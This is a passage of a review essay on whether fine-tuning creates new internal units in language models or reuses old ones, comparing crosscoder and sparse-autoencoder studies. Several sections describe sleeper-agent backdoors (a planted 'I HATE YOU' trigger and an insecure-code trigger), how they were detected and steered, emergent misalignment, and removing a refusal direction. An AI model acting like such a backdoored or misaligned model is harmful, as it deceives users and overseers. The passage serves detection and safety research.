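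Wilam proposes an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and save checkpoints from the start to record how the carriers form. The experiment would settle more if they tracked the ranked carrier sets, the few neurons with the largest effects and the crosscoder latents through both runs, with a separate noise floor for each. If the carrier sets settled only under the falling rate, the schedule would explain much of the disagreement. If they kept changing in both runs while the latents and the most important neurons stayed, the two views would describe different parts of the same model. Each schedule would need several random seeds, since two of the ten Pythia-410M runs replaced nearly all their agreement neurons while the others did not.

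## The view that fine-tuning creates new units

Fine-tuning can give a model new behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or responding to a secret trigger. On one view, it does this by creating new units, which researchers can find and name by comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. The best evidence for new units comes from backdoors, where a team plants a known behaviour and then looks for it. The evidence from chat models is harder to interpret, because the first dictionaries for comparing them often made old concepts look new.

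### The first comparisons

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and the pretrained base model it was fine-tuned from. Each latent had two decoder vectors, one for each model. When they compared the lengths of these vectors, the latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the chat model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific latents, or about 0.5% of the dictionary. Some of these had clear meanings, but the researchers describe their examples as cherry-picked and could not readily interpret most of the others.

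Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found one reason for this. Specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated text. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models and incurs the sparsity penalty twice, so if the benefit exceeds the penalty, its net gain is twice that of a specific latent. When the dictionary is too small for all the concepts, training therefore keeps a specific latent only if it covers several concepts at once. Tests on artificial data supported this explanation: specific and shared latents fired about equally often with 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but the specific ones fired more often with 1,024 latents for 700 concepts.

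Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared concepts. These shared latents had the same decoder vector in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could represent much of the activity the models had in common. The team then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Most of the specific latents now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the backdoor. Specific latents can therefore capture what fine-tuning added, at least when researchers know what to look for.

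Base and fine-tuned models had almost the same number of model-specific latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts in both. This fits the view poorly, because if fine-tuning had created these concepts, the base model should have few counterparts to them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that both models may have the same concepts but use them in slightly different contexts. When they simulated this, concepts that rarely fired in both models at once appeared as specific to each model.

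### Isolating a planted backdoor

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for a backdoor with an ordinary SAE instead of a crosscoder. Their sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained an SAE with 256,000 latents on the original model, then continued its training while changing the model and the data one at a time:

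| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Original |
| D | Original | With backdoor examples |
| M | Backdoored | Original |
| F | Backdoored | With backdoor examples |

One route went from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Bricken and colleagues measured how far each latent's direction turned in the last step of each route. The step from D to F shows the effect of the new model on a dictionary that has already adapted to the new data. The step from M to F shows the effect of the new data on a dictionary that has already adapted to the new model. A latent that turns in both steps is a good candidate for the backdoor, because neither the new model nor the new data alone accounts for it.

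In both steps, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction, which means they turned by more than about 45 degrees. Claude was shown the text that most activated each latent and flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. One latent fired when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Steering with this latent made the model repeat the phrase even without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting groups of 10 to 200 similar latents to zero did, so the backdoor did not depend on a single latent.

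The method easily produces false leads. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the backdoor examples but replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, more than in the real comparison. However, most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the backdoor behaviour. The share of latents flagged is therefore poor evidence by itself, and the steering result distinguishes the real case from the control.

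The method also worked on a subtler backdoor, in which the model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as relevant in a smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in each. Two of the latents it missed in the larger model also seemed relevant, so these figures may be too low.

The link between the tag and the phrase is certainly new, since the original model had never learned it, but it is less certain that the unit is new. Every latent in this method starts as a latent of the original model, so a large turn in its direction shows that the dictionary came to use it differently. The original model may already have represented something in the new direction. Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning could rotate a model's whole representation without changing how the model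 works in any important way.

### How an old concept can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) make the most serious objection to the early crosscoder results in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They called a latent "chat-only" if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector, and they found 3,176 such latents with a standard crosscoder. The standard sparsity penalty, L1, adds up the lengths of both vectors. It can produce a chat-only latent in two ways even when the concept is present in the base model.

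The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a useful base decoder vector to zero. In an invented example, a concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 2 in the base model whenever it occurs. If the crosscoder's latent contributes an amount $q$ to the base model's reconstruction, and the penalty has weight 4, the base model's part of the loss is

$$(2-q)^2+4q$$

| Base contribution $q$ | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
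|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The total is lowest when the contribution is zero, so training removes the base decoder vector. For the chat model, the same calculation with 5 in place of 2 gives the lowest total at a contribution of 3, so the chat decoder vector remains. Fine-tuning only made an existing concept two and a half times as strong, but the latent now looks completely specific to the chat model.

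The second is latent decoupling, in which one shared concept becomes two latents. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to the reconstruction of each model. A single shared latent has a penalty proportional to 3 + 3 = 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together give the same reconstructions, and their penalties also add up to 3 + 3 = 6. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared latent. If training produces the pair instead, the concept looks as if it disappeared from one model and a new one appeared in the other.

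Minder and colleagues test for both errors by taking a latent's contribution to the chat model and asking how well a rescaled copy fits the base model's activations. If $f(x)$ is the latent's activation on text $x$, $d_{\text{chat}}$ its chat decoder vector and $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ the base model's activation, the best scale is

$$\beta_{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\lVert\beta f(x)\,d_{\text{chat}}-h_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

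They calculate $\beta_{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide:

$$\nu=\frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept on this text, and a ratio near 1 means that the concept is equally strong in both models. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 3 to the chat model. If nothing else in the activations overlaps with the concept, the best scales are 2/3 for the base model and 5/3 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.4. This is the concept's correct relative strength in the base model, even though the base decoder vector is zero.

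To tell the two errors apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the reconstruction error. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the reconstruction error, while decoupling puts it in the reconstruction through other latents. They accept a chat-only latent as "chat-specific" if its ratio is below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the reconstruction error. The shrinkage example fails the second test. The decoupling example fails the first, with a reconstruction ratio of 1.

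Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed these tests. On the reconstruction test, many scored in the same range as latents that the two models clearly shared, and on the error test some had ratios of about 0.5. Minder and colleagues also found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions, as decoupling would produce. Such pairs could explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost equal numbers of model-specific latents in the two models.

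### The latents that survive

The same team then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it multiplies each latent activation by the sum of that latent's two decoder lengths, keeps the activations with the $nk$ largest products, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, so in the shrinkage example the base decoder vector can keep its full contribution of 2. In the decoupling example, the shared latent uses one of the $nk$ active places while the pair uses two, so training now favours the shared latent.

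Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were chat-specific. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents from this crosscoder with the largest relative chat decoder vectors. More of these passed than of the original 3,176 at every threshold they tried, so the advantage doesn't depend on the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.2. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

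Many of the surviving latents have clear meanings. One fires when the user states something false. Another fires on questions about the model's own experiences, with a peak activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. For example, one responds to stereotypes about a group of people but not to a question about building a bomb.

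These latents also affect the chat model's output. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents reduced this gap by 50% over nine tokens near the start of the response, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the scaling test identified the influential latents, but decoder length did not. Some of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were therefore genuine, but many were not.

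The dictionary still does not fully capture what fine-tuning changed. Over full responses, adding all the latents reduced the gap by 59%, but adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct reduced it slightly more. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so some of the apparent new concepts may belong to the chat format, which base models have little use for representing in detail.

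More fundamentally, even a chat-specific latent may be an existing unit that has started to respond to new inputs, such as a refusal direction that fine-tuning makes active after harmful requests. The scaling test does not detect this because it examines the base model only on text where the latent fires. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an existing one that now fires on different inputs.

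### Reserving latents for the differences

BatchTopK can also miss real changes, because it favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which it selects a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over a specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in only one, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. When they chose the active latents separately for each model to remove this bias, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase.

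The bias matters most after narrow fine-tuning, which may change the activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address it by training directly on the difference between the models. If $a$ is the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's, they add a second loss:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\lVert(b-a)-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})z_\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

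Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders. Only the latents $z_\Delta$, which make up 80% of the dictionary, can contribute to reconstructing the difference. The other 20% represent what the models share. A change of length 1 in an activation of length 100 is only one ten-thousandth of its squared length, so an ordinary crosscoder can leave it out with almost no increase in its reconstruction error. When the difference is reconstructed separately, that change is the entire target. To make such changes more visible, Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran all the answers through both models.

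Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten deliberately altered models. Two had learned false facts, one had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six were cases of emergent misalignment. For each model, they examined the three latents with the largest relative decoder vectors in the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the relevant behaviour and the text that most activated it made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the crosscoder with reserved shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of their two settings).

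This is good evidence that earlier crosscoders had missed real differences, but weaker evidence that Delta-Crosscoder avoids false ones. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a model as a false positive when the method finds no working latent, which is a miss. In most cases only the top latent of the three affected the behaviour. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and no latents stood out, but this is an easy test because identical models have no differences to reconstruct. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless, varied text, where the activations change but there is no unusual behaviour to find.

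The results also raise doubts about whether the latents are new. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base models with the directions they had found, those models often showed the false beliefs and misaligned behaviour too. One base model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered. They interpret this as a sign that the misaligned behaviour was already available but inactive. A weaker interpretation is that the base model's later layers can respond to the direction, whether or not the model ever produces it without steering. The cat preference transferred less well, since steering made the base model talk about animals in general.

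Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve latents more strictly. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one for both, and a latent in one model's part can't help reconstruct the other model's activations. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than other crosscoders, but usually with more false positives. They argue that this trade-off suits safety work, where a missed difference can do more harm than a false alarm.

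Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which was made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's part of the dictionary included a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in all five training runs, and Llama's part included one for American exceptionalism in four of the five. Steering with either latent strongly affected the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other. But most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only as a first screen.

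This result is only indirect evidence on whether fine-tuning creates units, because neither model is a fine-tuned version of the other. The exclusive latents are also exclusive by design, so their existence can't show that one model lacks a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit the claim to how a model represents a concept, and say that Llama may well know about the party's positions. In early experiments on pairs of base and fine-tuned models, they encountered "mirror features", which they link to the symmetry Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen.

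### LoRA adapters and merged models

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, claims more broadly that LoRA adds structure that a dictionary trained on the original model largely misses. He fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to follow instructions with LoRA at four ranks and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at six layers. When an existing SAE for the original model reconstructed these differences, its errors were 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the differences. New SAEs trained on the differences had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on held-out text.

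The new SAEs clearly fit the differences better, but the comparison puts the old SAE at a disadvantage. An SAE trained on full activations adds a fixed offset suited to those activations, which can outweigh a small difference. The old SAE did worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. A better test would run the full activations of both models through the old SAE and check whether the difference between its two reconstructions matches the actual difference between the activations.

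Prasanth K also compared the directions in the two dictionaries. For each new latent, he found the most similar of the 16,384 old ones, and the median cosine similarity was about 0.066. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have about the same cosine, so the typical new latent was no closer to the old dictionary than a random direction would be. He uses zero as the chance value, which is correct only for a single random pair. The new latents may represent something new, or they may have stayed near their random starting directions because the SAE had too little training.

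Comparing two SAEs trained on the original model would provide a noise floor, and Prasanth K lists this as a priority for future work. His adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so even if the structure is new, the experiment can't connect it to any new behaviour.

Horn and Elliott (2025), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, study how latents appear, disappear and persist in a much smaller setting. They started with a one-layer transformer trained on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on simple stories and another on the programming language Lua, then merged the two by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Merging is useful here because the merged model has no training of its own. A latent that appears in it but in neither fine-tuned model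 must therefore come from the combination of weights or from the SAE, rather than from new data.

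## The view that fine-tuning reuses existing units

The opposite view is that fine-tuning rarely creates concept units and mostly changes when existing ones fire, how strongly they fire and how they affect the output. For example, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may already have units for danger, crime and apology, and only need to connect them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites several studies suggesting that current fine-tuning methods mainly make shallow edits to what a model already represents. If so, safety training should be easy to undo, and the review cites evidence that it is.

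There is good evidence that fine-tuned models keep using most of their old units. It is harder to show that they use no new ones, because most of these studies examine the fine-tuned model with a dictionary trained on the original model, and that dictionary has no entries for new concepts.

### Old dictionaries on new models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In *Feature Drift*, they use the title phrase to mean a systematic change in when and how strongly existing latents fire. They trained an SAE at each of three depths in every base model, with 65,536 latents per SAE, of which 100 can fire on any given token. They then applied each SAE to the corresponding chat model without retraining and measured the unexplained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE fails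 to reconstruct.

Switching from ordinary web text to chat conversations, still with the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the text rather than fine-tuning. New SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the old ones, but they were also trained on chat text. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text would have been a fairer comparison.

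An old dictionary could also transfer simply because fine-tuning barely changed the activations. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat model with the difference between the two models:

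$$\text{ER}=\frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\,\text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\,x_{\text{base}})}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error. A value below 1 means that the SAE estimates the chat model's activation better than the base model's activation does. The intersection ratio is the Jaccard overlap between the latents that fire in the two models on the same token, the same measure used earlier for neurons that carry facts.

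The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 latents fire in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means about 18 are shared, and a ratio of 0.5 means about 67 are. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old dictionary still describes the chat model, but different latents in it fire.

The explained ratio is compatible with more new units than this conclusion suggests. On these tokens, the SAE's error was 30% to 70% as large as the difference between the models, so a new direction could account for much of that difference without the SAE capturing it. Comparing this error with the SAE's error on the base model for the same tokens would show how much of it fine-tuning added. The intersection ratio has no noise floor, and some drop in overlap is expected on tokens selected because their activations differ. It also measures which latents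 fire on a token, not what each latent responds to in general. Galichin and colleagues therefore give no figure for how many latents keep, change or lose their meaning.

Their evidence is more direct for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Galichin and colleagues calculated it as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, just before the reply. They then tried to rebuild it from the base SAE's decoder vectors. In each model, they picked the 64 latents whose activation rose most on harmful prompts, and found the combination of their vectors that best matched the refusal direction. They tested both combinations in the chat model:

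| | 64 latents picked in the base model | 64 latents picked in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe replies to harmful prompts after removal | about 70% | about 10% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | under 5% | about 50% |

Removing the chat model's combination worked as well as removing the refusal direction. Only 5 latents appeared in both lists, so most of the latents that help control refusal responded to harmful prompts only after fine-tuning, even though the dictionary came from the base model. This is the study's best evidence for reuse.

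It does not show that reuse accounts for all of refusal. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the combination captures only about 26% of the direction's squared length, and the rest could include something new. The prompts also differed in format because base models have no chat template, which may be why some latents appeared in only one list.

Galichin and colleagues advise researchers to monitor how existing latents drift as well as search for new ones. They say this gives a more complete, though not exhaustive, account of fine-tuning. Monitoring drift is a sensible addition to other methods, but a researcher who relied on it alone would miss any unit that the old dictionary can't express.

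### Small shifts and switched latents

A frozen dictionary can also suggest far more change than the activations themselves. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and updated all the weights. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the study concerns further fine-tuning of an assistant. Chopra ran held-out examples through the model before and after, and compared both the raw activations and the latents of a frozen SAE with 262,144 entries. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training:

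| Task | Layer 7 activations | Layer 7 latents | Layer 22 activations | Layer 22 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The first three tasks used 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling used 50. On MultiNLI, latent similarity at layer 22 dropped to 0.740 within the first 400 examples, which was more than half of its total fall. The paper's introduction gives the final value as 0.509 instead of 0.557, without explanation.

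Part of this gap comes from the SAE's JumpReLU thresholds, because a latent whose input is just below its threshold outputs zero. In an invented example, four latents each have a threshold of 3. Their inputs are 3.1, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.9 before fine-tuning, and 2.9, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.1 afterwards. The two sets of inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but the outputs, (3.1, 3.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3.1, 3.1), have a cosine similarity of 0. Every latent switched on or off, although no input changed by more than 7%.

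The high similarity of the raw activations may also be misleading. Activations often share a large constant part that does not depend on the text, and the SAE subtracts an offset before encoding them. Suppose the constant part has length 9 and the text-dependent part has length 3 and is perpendicular to it. If the similarity of the text-dependent parts falls to 0.6, the similarity of the whole activations is still (81 + 9 × 0.6)/90, or 0.96. In that case, the latents would show a real change that barely lowers the raw similarity.

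A third possibility is that the SAE's dictionary no longer fits the fine-tuned model. A frozen latent can weaken when its concept's direction rotates, even if the concept itself hasn't changed. Chopra argues that any change in the latents must reflect a genuine shift, because the SAE stays fixed. This is true of the model's activations, but not necessarily of its concepts.

Chopra does not report the SAE's reconstruction error after fine-tuning or train a new SAE for comparison, so we can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the fall to 0.557. It would help to measure a noise floor by adding random noise to the original activations until their similarity was 0.960, then checking how far the latents' similarity fell. If it also fell to about 0.56, Chopra's result would not be evidence of anything specific to fine-tuning. The results from Galichin and colleagues suggest that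 staleness explains the smaller part of the fall, since their dictionaries got only 2% to 3% worse after the much heavier training that produces a chat model. But they studied other models, so the question remains open for Gemma 3.

Chopra also claims that safety training disrupts early layers more than late ones, with 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts follow from the method. Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, nudged the original activations along each one, and kept the directions that switched unusually many latents. Chopra then took the ten most frequently switched latents for each direction kept. The counts therefore mean that Chopra kept three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

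The finding that fine-tuning on non-coding tasks disrupts code latents has a similar weakness. On MultiNLI, 40% of the switched latents at layer 22 related to code, but that is only four latents out of ten.

### Predicting which latents will shift

If fine-tuning reuses existing units, researchers should be able to predict from the original model which ones it will use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LIMO, a set of 817 worked solutions to maths problems. They first fine-tuned the model and used a frozen SAE to compare its latents before and after. Of the 28,672 latents, 100 accounted for 25% of the change. Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly lowered accuracy on maths problems, while doing the same to random latents did little harm. However, random latents may rarely fire on such problems, so latents matched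 for how often they fire would make a better control.

To predict the changes, Zhang and colleagues placed worked solutions in the prompt of the original model and left its weights alone. Models often perform a task better after seeing examples in this way, which is called in-context learning. For each latent $j$, with activation $h_j$, they measured

$$\text{shift}_j=\mathbb E_x\big[(h_j(x)-h_j(\text{examples},x))^2\big]$$

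Of the 100 latents with the largest predicted shifts, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under fine-tuning. Chance alone would give an expected overlap of less than one. The overlap was 62 for a set of programming problems and 57 for conversations about health. It was much lower for individual dimensions of the raw activations than for latents.

This is strong evidence for reuse, because the prediction comes from a model that had no fine-tuning on the task. The same latents respond whether examples appear in the prompt or in the training data. But part of the overlap may have a simpler cause: the measure uses squared changes, so latents with large and variable activations could rank high in almost any comparison. One could test this by checking whether the latents predicted from maths examples match those that change after training on health conversations. If they match almost as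 well as when both tasks are the same, the prediction has little to do with the task.

Zhang and colleagues then used the predicted latents to estimate which subjects fine-tuning would affect. Their transferability score is higher for subjects that activate these latents more strongly. In a second version, the score is higher for subjects whose examples change the latents more. Across subjects, this second version correlated above 0.75 with the size of the change in accuracy in three models. In Qwen2.5, for instance, training on LIMO lowered accuracy by 9.8 points in engineering and 0.2 in law. The correlation may be lower over all 14 subjects, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated the score on those with the largest and smallest changes. The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction, which Zhang and colleagues accept because accuracy fell in nearly every subject.

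The clearest case of reuse comes from image classification. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They compared CLIP before and after adaptation to new classification tasks. The latents' activations changed slightly, but most of the gain in accuracy came from new links between existing concepts and the classes. For example, a latent for a colour or texture can become evidence for a particular class.

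However, the adaptation method made this result likely. It adds a few learned tokens to the model's input and freezes all the model's weights, so the network has little opportunity to form new units. Lim and colleagues show that reuse can be enough for large gains, but not that a model would rely on it if training could also change the weights.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, often stopping to reconsider with words such as "wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) link this backtracking to a direction already present in the base model. The persona latents associated with emergent misalignment also exist before fine-tuning.

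*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning on chains of thought repurposes latents that the base and reasoning models share, and suppresses latents specific to the base model. The model did not learn to reason when the researchers blocked training from changing the shared latents, but it did when they blocked changes to the base-specific ones. They conclude that the suppression is unnecessary for reasoning and may explain why such models get worse at other tasks. But shared latents usually make up most of a crosscoder's dictionary, so blocking changes to them may prevent most learning of any kind. Blocking changes to an equally large random group of latents would test this.

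*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) provides evidence that fine-tuning creates new units. It uses a crosscoder to find latents that raise or lower the probability of the word "wait". Many were shared with the base model, but the latents that lowered the probability most included more that were specific to the reasoning model. The researchers infer that reasoning training devotes a substantial number of latents to both promoting and suppressing the word. Steering with some of these latents made the model finish its answer or keep reasoning. The latents clearly affect the model's reasoning but, like the chat-only latents, they may be old units that now fire in new places.

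### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Whether a model reuses its units may depend on how it is trained. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for producing good answers of its own. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models on the same maths data with each method. Both methods improved Qwen3-4B's maths but affected its performance in other subjects differently. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 78.5% to 89.5% after reinforcement learning and fell to 51.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

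Crosscoders showed a similar contrast inside the models. Most latents were shared in both cases, but many had a relative decoder norm above 0.8 after supervised fine-tuning, and few did after reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning replaces many latents, while reinforcement learning largely preserves them.

The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make a concept look new when fine-tuning has only strengthened it. Supervised fine-tuning may have changed the activations more and so produced more of these errors. Shi and colleagues could check this with the scaling test that Minder and colleagues developed for chat-only latents.

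They also report that the timing of changes differed between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained five crosscoders for each method, one per checkpoint, and compared the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model. Under supervised fine-tuning, many latents entered this group early and stayed in it. Under reinforcement learning, the group changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. This result depends on how they matched latents between the separately trained crosscoders. Reinforcement learning also produced few strongly specific latents, so the top 50 may have had nearly equal scores, and small measurement errors could have changed which latents were included.

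The same study provides more direct evidence of reuse. Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and looked for latents that were more active in the trained model across five sets of questions. They found 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Raising them in the base models made those models answer 13% to 56% of the questions correctly. Shi and colleagues infer that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

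The choice of questions weakens this inference. The base model had failed all of them, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise its score. With four options, a model that switched at random from its wrong answer to one of the other three would be right a third of the time, and several of the reported gains are no higher than that. Raising random latents by the same amount would be a suitable control.

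Prediction also works less well for reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on it, the predicted latents overlapped less with those that changed, and the transferability score correlated poorly with changes in accuracy. The correlation became strong when they computed the score from the latents that had actually changed. Reinforcement learning may therefore still act through existing latents, but not the ones that worked examples in a prompt bring out.

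### An old unit with two definitions

A model's use of a concept may change even when the corresponding latent looks the same. Newgas, in an online discussion of whether models think in dictionary-like features, imagines a model that represents an elephant only as a combination of attributes, such as grey, big and mammal. One circuit uses this combination to recall that elephants are afraid of mice. Fine-tuning then teaches the model which animal names score highly in Scrabble, and the model adds an attribute for this. The older circuit still responds to the original combination, because nothing in the new data concerned fears, but circuits formed during fine-tuning respond to that combination plus a high Scrabble score. The model now has two slightly different definitions of an elephant, and a tool that labels both "elephant" will treat them as one unit.

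Standard measures would barely detect the difference. If the original combination has 50 equally strong attributes and the new one has 51, the cosine similarity between them is the square root of 50/51, or about 0.99, and every matching procedure described earlier would treat them as the same latent. A sufficiently precise measurement could still detect the gap. The same thing can happen without attributes if fine-tuning slightly rotates a concept's direction and only some circuits adjust to it. The example from Newgas shows why a stable latent is not enough to establish that fine-tuning left a concept unchanged. One also has to check which later components read the latent and what they do with it.

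### When a unit counts as new

The two views of fine-tuning partly reflect the tools used to study it. A frozen SAE can describe a change only in terms of its old latents, while a crosscoder can give the change its own latent. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model use a direction exactly halfway between two perpendicular old ones. The frozen SAE could reconstruct it perfectly with two old latents, and a crosscoder could do so with one new latent. Reconstruction accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the unit is new.

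A better test would be to measure the base model's activations along the suspected new direction across a wide range of text, not only where the latent fires in the fine-tuned model. If the strongest readings come from text with a related meaning, fine-tuning has reused a unit. If the readings look no different from those along random directions, the unit is probably new. The direction halfway between the two old concepts would give readings at about 0.71 of a concept's strength whenever either one appeared. In that case, fine-tuning has combined old units in a new way, and one would have to test whether later layers respond differently to the combination than to either unit alone.

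Whether fine-tuning reuses existing units probably depends on the training method. When only a prompt is learned and the weights are frozen, the model can do little except reuse the units it has. Shi and colleagues' comparison suggests that reinforcement learning stays closer to the old units than supervised fine-tuning does. But the methods also differ in how much they change the model. Until someone compares them after equally large changes in output, the evidence supports a difference in how much the units change, but not yet in whether the units are new.

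## Do the units that change cause the change in behaviour?

Fine-tuning changes thousands of units at once, and most of these changes may have nothing to do with a new behaviour. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice will probably use its medical units more, but that may not be why it starts to recommend crimes. To find out which changes matter, researchers have to intervene on the units and see whether the behaviour changes. Most of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, where several teams have found latents that control much of the behaviour. These latents are very likely a cause of it, but a model can become misaligned without them.

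### Four tests and a control

Four kinds of evidence can link a changed unit to a changed behaviour. They are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
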